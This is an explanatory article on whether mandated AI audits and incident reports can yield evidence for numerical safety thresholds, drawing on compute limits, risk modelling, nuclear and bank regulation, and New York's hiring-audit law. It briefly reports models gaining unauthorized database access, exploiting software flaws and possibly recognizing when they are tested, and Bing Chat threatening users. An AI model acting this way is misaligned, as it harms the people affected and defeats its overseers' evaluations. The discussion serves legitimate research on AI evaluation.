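# Do mandated AI audits generate the evidence needed to set safety thresholds?

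## What the laws require and why they are expected to produce evidence

Laws on artificial intelligence mostly regulate the procedures companies follow, without specifying how safe the resulting system has to be. An employer has to commission an audit, a government department has to fill in an assessment, a software provider has to compile a technical file, and a developer has to notify the state after a serious incident. Each of these is a procedural mandate, a legal duty to carry out and document a process without having to achieve a particular result. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compared regulatory regimes and found no major framework that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

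Many supporters of these laws regard them as a first stage. They argue that because nobody can yet say with much confidence where to set limits for AI, companies should follow the procedures now, and regulators should later use the resulting records to decide on limits. That plan works only if the records are good enough to support those decisions, and some of the mandates are old enough for their records to be examined.

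### Four kinds of duty

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is the standard example of an audit mandate. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how the tool's outcomes differ by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer posts a summary online.

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, usually written by the system's user or developer. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is binding but not a statute, requires federal departments to complete a long questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into service. Conformity documentation, which is closer to product law, consists of the technical file and declaration a provider uses to show that a product meets legal requirements. The European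 Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, policing or the courts, before they reach the market.

An incident report notifies an authority that a system caused, or nearly caused, a harm defined in law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, gives the largest developers fifteen days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Incident reporting is the only one of the four duties that begins with something going wrong, since audits, assessments and conformity files describe a system whether or not it ever hurts anyone.

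Other fields have rules that require a specific result. US consumer law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test whether a toy meets that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from more dangerous industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

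Local Law 144 sets no numerical threshold. An employer whose tool selects men at twice the rate of women meets the audit requirement once the auditor has done the calculations and the summary is online, though the employer may still be liable under anti-discrimination law. The AI Act comes closer to requiring a result. Koessler and colleagues point out that it requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define acceptable risk numerically. Supporters hope the records will eventually provide a number.

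In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the same distinction using different terms: process regulation, which limits how developers do things, and substantive regulation, which limits what they may do. In their example from food regulation, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive regulation.

### Three kinds of threshold

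To set a limit on AI, a regulator would first have to choose what to measure. The simplest candidate is a compute threshold, the number of computing operations used in training above which legal duties apply. The AI Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California's SB 53 sets it at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold. Yet US government testers had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards).

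A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets one where a model can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have so far written these thresholds themselves. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that the thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has reached one because the companies often rely on internal tests. Ability is also only a proxy for danger, since capability thresholds do not express how likely or severe a harm would be (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

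A risk threshold does express that, because it limits the tolerated probability and severity of harm, like the aviation figure above. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a rule under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such limits the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. But they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for that decision. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

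These types of threshold need very different evidence. A legislature can set a compute threshold with hardly any data on harm, and several have done so. A defensible capability threshold requires test results and some reason to believe that the tested ability leads to injury or loss. A risk threshold requires an estimate of how often harm happens and how bad it is, as well as a political judgement about how much harm to tolerate, which no dataset can supply. The hope is therefore mainly that mandated records will inform later capability and risk thresholds.

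### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have created new liability for harms from AI and required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models. In his veto message, quoted in part in an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution unless it was "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

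Those two positions are hard to reconcile when the analysis does not exist yet. The working group that Newsom then convened called this difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term it took from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities leap suddenly, the government may no longer be able to reduce the harm at all.

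The dilemma is sharper for some AI harms than for others. Bommasani and colleagues separate harms with established evidence, such as scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, from those where the evidence was growing but unclear in June 2025, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Some experts thought the dangers in the second group were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, describes previously hypothetical risks as serious and documented, citing models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. These incidents make inaction harder to defend, but they help much less with setting a threshold, because a handful of known cases shows that such events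 can happen but not how often.

Bommasani and colleagues propose policies designed first to produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and their pre-release tests, and independent evaluators would check the claims. Once a model was in use, a reporting system would collect reports of actual harms, starting with a tightly defined set of events to keep the reports consistent. Officials would periodically review the reports and revise the criteria. Bommasani and colleagues expect this system to let governments begin using data to weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits. They had reason to think there was much to learn, since major developers' average scores for public disclosure in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index were 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on the effects of models in use.

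Their support for this sequence comes largely from other industries. Pesticide regulators work from toxicity studies and data on human exposure, and re-evaluate products as knowledge changes. Building codes arrived at exact figures, such as a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches, through much trial and error. But this process can be slow. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US federal government required seat belts in new cars only in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that society has a fraction of that time with AI. The difference in how things are measured matters more for the data. Stair height can be measured with a ruler, but SB 53 lets each developer choose the standards and methods in its own safety framework, the published rules by which it assesses and responds to severe risks.

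SB 53 is the clearest attempt to put the sequence into law. In July 2025 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded the bill with new disclosure duties, which *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented as building on the working group's "trust, but verify" approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks for future policy. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus among state bills on published safety frameworks.

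The second stage of the plan is much vaguer than the first. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state should update its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Any change requires action by the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These definitions determine only which companies the law covers, so limiting how much risk those companies may run would take a further political decision.

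### Objections to disclosure first

Casper and colleagues criticize the demand for evidence when opponents of regulation use it to resist every kind of rule. They argue that this closely resembles the campaigns against tobacco regulation in the 1960s and climate policy in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to postpone action. They also doubt that the evidence would emerge on its own, because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. And researchers study what is easy to measure, so a government that acts only on existing findings will neglect whatever is hard to study.

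Casper and colleagues favor starting with disclosure. They think limited understanding of a problem can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because governments come to understand the problem through them, and the downside of making them too broad is some unnecessary paperwork. They list fifteen process measures, from registering models to reporting incidents. When they checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, including the EU, China and the United States, they judged that none fully required independent third-party risk assessment.

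The disagreement is over how long substantive rules should wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the California law for lacking a duty to mitigate catastrophic risk. Defenders can answer that SB 53 does require a company to follow the framework it has published. This constrains the company, but the company also decides how strict its framework will be.

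Another worry is symbolic compliance, in which a firm completes the required steps and paperwork but its conduct, and what the public knows about it, barely change. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a version of this, which they call "transparency washing". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* leaves open whether the reports under SB 53 will contain meaningful information or tend toward boilerplate. A critic cited in *Bounding the Black Box* complains that providers in Europe largely certify themselves, without independent technical scrutiny.

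Missing or distorted information may be a bigger problem for reusing the records than dull paperwork. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice against writing down dangers at all, because an opposing lawyer might find the document. Koessler and colleagues expect that a risk threshold would tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Under a disclosure-first plan, companies that know their reports will be used to set later limits therefore have a reason to understate risks before any limit exists. Too much information can also be a problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses the older idea of "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information.

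Part of the case for mandates still holds because it does not depend on reusable data. Casper and colleagues argue that a company has an incentive to manage its risks well once courts and the public can examine its records, and that courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. One honest memo can matter in a lawsuit even if it is useless for statistical analysis. Likewise, a developer's framework can help hold it to its commitments even if no other developer's framework resembles it. A mandate might therefore be worth keeping for accountability even if it is nearly useless for setting a threshold, and evidence that it improves accountability is not evidence that it helps set thresholds.

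### Five questions for a mandated dataset

Setting a threshold requires pooling and comparing records, so the records must meet a higher standard than they would for holding one company to account. The following questions test whether a set of records meets that standard.

1. Does anyone know who should have reported? An official can treat a missing audit as a violation only if it is clear that the law applied. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York, where a company could decide for itself whether it fell under the law and the result was widespread null compliance, a state of public knowledge in which outsiders cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one. Nor can they tell what share of the whole the published audits represent.

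2. Does the measure track the harm? A precise number can be about the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study of benchmarks intended to assess whether AI systems are harmless, many of which turned out to reflect a model's general capability more than anything else.

3. Does everyone measure it the same way? Anterola and colleagues show how much can hang on this in their comparison of cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm and OpenAI's on what a model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's line without reaching Google DeepMind's.

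4. Do the records show missing cases and exposure? Exposure is the amount of use (miles, applicants, queries) by which one must divide incidents to get a rate. Ten failures in a thousand uses and ten in a billion call for different rules, which is why the aviation limit is per flight-hour. Missing cases spoil the other half of the fraction. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Rare disasters are harder still, since a clean record may only be a short one: the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

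5. Can a regulator or researcher obtain it? Companies publishing reports under SB 53 may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. A regulator could set a limit from the full set, but outside researchers could check the reasoning only as far as the redactions let them.

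## How a safety threshold is derived from data

To set a numerical safety limit, a regulator has to link a kind of harm to something a tester can measure. In about six steps, the regulator names the harm, chooses how much of it to tolerate, works out how it comes about, looks for a measurable indicator, estimates how the indicator relates to the harm, and adds a margin for error. Records and experiments can help with most of these steps, but not with choosing how much harm to tolerate, which is a value judgement. They only partly determine the margin, which also depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be.

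### The six steps in an invented case

Suppose a regulator worries that criminals will use an AI model to shut down hospital computer systems. All the hospital figures below are invented.

The regulator has to define the harm carefully, because the number depends on whether it counts every shutdown or only those that injure patients, over what period, and in which countries. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where the limit was 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later became 100 in a million for all three combined. The total stayed about the same, but someone who compared the two figures without knowing what each covered would think the rule had become more than three times looser.

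Hospitals also suffered cyberattacks before AI, so the regulator will probably want to limit the increase that AI causes. Measuring that increase requires a baseline, and developers use different ones, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a shifting baseline could let total risk climb unnoticed if each new model is only slightly riskier than the last.

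The next step is to set the tolerated level of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators in other industries seem to have copied limits from one another. Some have looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and a few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Better accident statistics would not close this 100,000-fold gap, because each figure depends on judgements about how much a life is worth, how much to spend on safety, and whether it is worse to block something harmless or to allow something dangerous. The regulator in the hospital case decides to tolerate 0.01 shutdowns a year, or one a century on average.

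The simplest model of how the harm arises is a multiplication:

expected events per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds

If criminals make 200 attempts a year, the success probability can be at most 0.01 ÷ 200 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A fuller model breaks the attack into stages. An attacker who gets into the network one time in ten, then spreads through it one time in twenty, then locks the systems one time in a hundred will succeed one time in 20,000. Each stage is easier to study than the whole attack, and the breakdown shows where a defence would help most. However, the model can understate the risk if it leaves out alternative routes. An attacker who can get in through either a phishing email or a software flaw, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a 19% chance of getting in, but a model with only one of those routes would put the chance at 10%.

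The regulator can't measure the success probability by having criminals attack real hospitals, so it needs an indicator, such as how often the AI model completes the attack on a simulated hospital network. The regulator then has to estimate how the success rate in the simulation relates to the rate in real hospitals. If research showed that attacks succeed a tenth as often against real hospitals, the limit in the simulation could be ten times higher than the limit for real hospitals. Without such research, the regulator might treat the two rates as equal.

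The margin covers possible errors in the regulator's estimates. If criminals might make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 200, the highest acceptable success probability falls from 0.00005 to 0.00001.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a tester runs the simulated attack *n* times and it never works. The true success probability could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no successful attack at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

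(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the success probability is no higher than 0.00005, the tester needs 3 ÷ 0.00005 = 60,000 trials in which the attack never succeeds. A single success would raise the requirement to about 95,000 trials.

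| Attempts a year (invented) | Tolerated events a year (invented) | Highest acceptable success probability | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 6,000 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

The value judgement about how many shutdowns to accept also determines how much evidence the regulator needs. An afternoon of automated testing is enough to check a limit of one shutdown a year, but a limit of one a century may be impossible to check.

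The same arithmetic applies to incident records. At 200 real attempts a year, it would take 300 years to accumulate 60,000 attempts. Ten years without a shutdown would still leave a success probability of 0.0015 plausible, which is 30 times the limit. Two or three shutdowns in the first few years would be enough to show that the risk is too high, but incident records can hardly ever show that a risk is as low as this limit.

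Another problem with testing is that the rule of three assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 60,000 slight variations of one attack mostly tests the same weakness repeatedly. Small variations can also change the outcome. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in formatting. Real failures also tend to arrive in clusters, because once somebody finds a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it.

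It is just as hard to make tests realistic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, where participants worried that models may recognize when they are being tested and that developers may game the tests. Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows, so a model that never succeeds with a little might succeed with more. Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which models improved by up to 59% when testers let them process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off.

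Actual test samples are far smaller than 60,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in two of ten attempts in April 2026, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that such a result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Many researchers do not report such ranges. A review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) in *EvalSafetyGap*, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a very large test may not stay valid for long, because changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

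*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way to organize such tests. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its inner workings. This keeps the value judgement separate from the measurement, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published figure. The method suits the paper's own example, an automatic braking system, fairly well. But it covers only random disturbances to a system's inputs, not deliberate attacks, which are the main concern in the hospital case.

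### What the compute limits stand in for

The limits already in law, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, make sense mainly in relation to the models of their time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed that year's frontier models between the two figures. The European limit of 10<sup>25</sup> therefore covered the largest existing models, while the American limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, set in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, would cover only their successors. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the American figure arbitrary, collects estimates of 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Google's Gemini 1.5. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53.

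The AI Act uses compute as a proxy, presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with other models and doesn't specify an amount of harm, so nobody could derive a number of injuries or a sum of money from the compute limit.

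The proxy is also incomplete. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model trained with about a tenth of the computing set as the European limit. The European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, because the Act lets officials consider other criteria. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European limit and the revoked American one don't count the computing a model uses when it runs. The corporate attack test shows how much that computing can add. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says no regulator has an independent technical way to check the training figures that developers report. It also mentions a recommendation to raise the European limit to 10<sup>26</sup>.

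These faults matter less if the compute limit only decides which models need further scrutiny, which is how Koessler and colleagues think regulators should use it. If a model crosses the limit without being dangerous, its developer only has to do some testing and paperwork. The US four-fifths rule is similarly rough, treating a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to change the metric as well as the number, since compute may become a worse guide over time.

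### From test scores to expected harm

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. This requires modeling how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and finding the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The researchers observed that AI companies at the time mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was.

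*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a procedure for estimating the missing probabilities. It starts with an attack scenario without AI and uses historical cases to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Typically, they consider a benchmark task, assume it is the hardest one the model can solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group using that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, along with their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges to produce a range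 for the total damage.

The result would be a statement such as "if a model scores above a certain level, expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year, with 90% confidence." A regulator who had decided that $1 billion a year was too much could use that score as the threshold.

Expert judgement can fill gaps in the data, but it needs checking. In one check, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with a long record of past attacks to draw on. Experts do worse when they have to predict what AI will be able to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biosecurity and biology experts expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests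 found that it already had.

One remedy is to start with the experts' estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics, which give a formula for doing this. Suppose experts estimate the probability of failure at one in 1,000 and give that estimate the weight of 1,000 trials. If a tester then runs 1,000 real trials without a failure, the estimate falls to one in 2,000. The method makes good use of scarce data, but an overconfident initial estimate will take a lot of evidence to correct.

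A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. Nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. To scale up the process, the researchers also had language models stand in for experts, and these gave lower estimates of the total risk than the humans did, with narrower ranges. The human experts differed most over quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and a threshold for advanced models would depend on the estimates for more capable AI. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

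Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of multiplication to AI companies' published thresholds. Their work shows how much the result depends on the choice of data. Their baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, counting only what victims reported to it. A limit based on the FBI figure would start from a total about 30 times smaller.

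Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than to annual harm. The weakest inputs are their assumptions about how much each restriction on access reduces harm, for which they cite no measurements. They also leave out any help AI gives to defenders. The only dollar result they regard as firm is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of baselines.

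They give no number for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited. Existing tests mostly measure what a model knows and reveal little about the later stages, where the main obstacles are practical skill and physical equipment. For cybersecurity, they propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated corporate attack at least once within a fixed computing budget and number of trials. This trigger does not depend on the dollar figures, and no model met it before 2026.

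Anterola and colleagues think that incident reports under SB 53 and the AI Act could become an "invaluable resource" for improving such estimates. However, Murray and colleagues left AI incident reports out of their models because there were too few, and because reports about old models may reveal little about new ones. Jackson and colleagues add that incident databases often record what happened but not what the AI contributed. They also expect the AI-free baseline to disappear, because once attackers use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe how often similar attacks succeed without it.

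The relationships between a model's inputs are also uncertain. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, but Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. For example, a more capable AI may raise the chance of success at every stage of an attack at once. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairwise connections, and there are hardly any data on them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which factors affect which others and how strongly. Critics can then see each connection and dispute it separately, but the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

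### Nuclear power: from reports to risk limits

Much of this method comes from the nuclear industry. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller events. Its analysts drew event trees, which show what can happen after a fault such as a burst pipe, depending on whether each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which work back from a system's failure to its possible causes.

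A review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important, and interest in the study's methods revived.

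In 1986 the Commission adopted numerical safety goals. Under one of them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans' risk of dying in an accident was about five in 10,000 a year, so the goal works out at about five in 10 million. The Commission took the accident risk from statistics but chose the 0.1% itself. Nobody can directly observe a risk that small, so the Commission's staff use a substitute goal, that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

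Mandatory reports help keep the calculation consistent with experience. An operator must send the Commission a written report within 60 days of certain events, including many that harm nobody, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. Analysts use the reports to estimate how often equipment fails. They also calculate the probability that each event would have led to core damage, and track events where it was at least one in a million. Serious accidents are too rare to provide much data, so the evidence comes mostly from near misses.

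US regulators use the safety goals to help decide which safety measures to require, as Koessler and colleagues describe, and not as a pass mark for each plant. Other numbers affect individual operators more directly. When an operator wants to change the approved design or operation of a plant, an added core-damage risk below one in a million a year counts as very small under the Commission's guidance, and the Commission would not normally consider an increase above one in 100,000. A plant with more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation can expect extra inspections. That limit is about as close as regulators come to setting a threshold directly from reports, and it works because they know how many hours each reactor has run.

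### Bank stress tests: one scenario for everyone

The US Federal Reserve uses mandated data to calculate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It does not try to estimate the probability of a financial crisis. In the 2024 test, all 31 banks faced the same scenario, in which unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 36%. The banks must supply detailed data on standard forms, including monthly records of individual mortgages and credit card accounts. The Federal Reserve puts these data into its own models, so a bank cannot improve its result by making optimistic forecasts.

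Under a rule adopted in 2020, the result helps set each bank's capital requirement. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For example, if a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% in the scenario and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the 0.5, or 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum for all banks gives a requirement of 8%. The very largest banks must hold more. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

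The data determine how far this bank's capital falls in the test, but officials choose how severe the recession is. They also chose the 4.5% minimum and the 2.5% minimum buffer. A harsher scenario would raise every bank's requirement without any new information about the banks. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, complaining that it kept important parts of its models secret. Publishing the models in full would let outsiders check them, but it might also help banks arrange their portfolios to suit the test.

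### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both systems depend on regulators knowing who has to report. The United States has fewer than a hundred working power reactors and a few dozen banks large enough for the test. They all report using the same definitions, and the regulator also knows the exposure, in hours of operation or dollars of loans. The models are based on long experience of how pumps break and borrowers default. Regulators can also do their own calculations with data that the public doesn't see.

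Frontier AI shares the first of these advantages, since only a few companies train the most capable models. Regulators could also write common definitions and demand usage figures, but other differences would remain. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear-style analysis works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. A reactor also runs for decades, often alongside others of similar design, so a ten-year-old report can still be informative. AI developers replace their models within months, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took eleven years to get from its first big study to its safety goals.

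Harm from AI can also occur where the developer does not see it. When a borrower defaults, the loss appears in the bank's own accounts, and when a valve sticks, the operator's own staff find it. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer may see only ordinary-looking requests for help with code, and the hospital may never learn that AI was involved. Requiring only the developer to report incidents would miss many such cases. Misuse also differs from mechanical failure because attackers respond to defences and look for the weakest point in a safety system.

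The stress test may be the better model for AI because it does not require estimating the probability of a disaster. A regulator could give every frontier developer the same simulated attack, run the test itself and require stronger safeguards from those whose models did worst. The completion test that Anterola and colleagues propose comes close to this. It would also help meet the condition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. But the Federal Reserve can base its scenarios on earlier recessions and its loss estimates on decades of defaults, and an AI regulator has no comparable history. Capital also absorbs losses from any cause, while an AI safeguard usually works against one kind of misuse. A developer that passed a test simulating an attack on hospital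 networks might still be unprepared for an attack on a power grid.

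## Which employers published hiring audits in New York

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, has no list of the employers that must audit their hiring software, whereas nuclear and banking regulators know which companies owe them reports. Employers that think the law covers their tools post the audits on their own websites and don't have to send the city a copy, so anyone studying the audits has to search one website at a time.

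### Who has to publish, and what

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers and employment agencies to have an automated tool audited if they use it to screen job applicants, or staff up for promotion, in the city. It places no duty on the companies that develop the tools. Most employers rent their software from these companies, so they usually have to produce an audit without direct access to the model or its training data. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Several employers can rely on one audit of a shared tool, but an employer that has already used the tool must first contribute its own records.

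Before using the tool, the employer has to post the date of the latest audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's selection or scoring rate and impact ratio. It also has to post the number of people whose sex or race was unknown and the date it began using the tool. It must keep this information online until six months after it last uses the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them, though a line on its careers page is enough.

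The law took practical effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses a covered tool without a valid audit commits a new violation every day. The first violation can cost up to $500, and later ones between $500 and $1,500. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early study of how employers responded to the law, the theoretical maximum is $547,500 a year, but the real maximum is uncertain because the law does not specify whether to count violations per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

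### One tool, two different duties

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or from other evidence.

Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring software (the figures are invented). The first bases its decision 40% on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. It needs an audit because the score carries the most weight. The second gives 40% to the interview and 30% to the score, so it doesn't need one. Under the rule's wording, an employer that gave the score and the interview 50% each would also be exempt, because neither outweighs the other. An applicant to both firms would get the same score,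 but only the first firm would have to publish anything about the software.

The second employer would lose its exemption if it also used the score to decide whom to interview, since at that stage it would be relying on the score alone. The city's rules give a similar example of software that only screens résumés and schedules interviews but still needs an audit. An outsider couldn't notice the difference without knowing how the company makes its decisions. Even the official weights may not help much, because a busy manager can follow the score far more closely than company policy suggests. Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

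A regulator considering a limit on impact ratios would want results from every employer that uses a given product, including those that give its score slightly less weight. But under Local Law 144, a widely used product could have only one published audit, or none.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for hiring audits as a determined job applicant might. The students searched 391 employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

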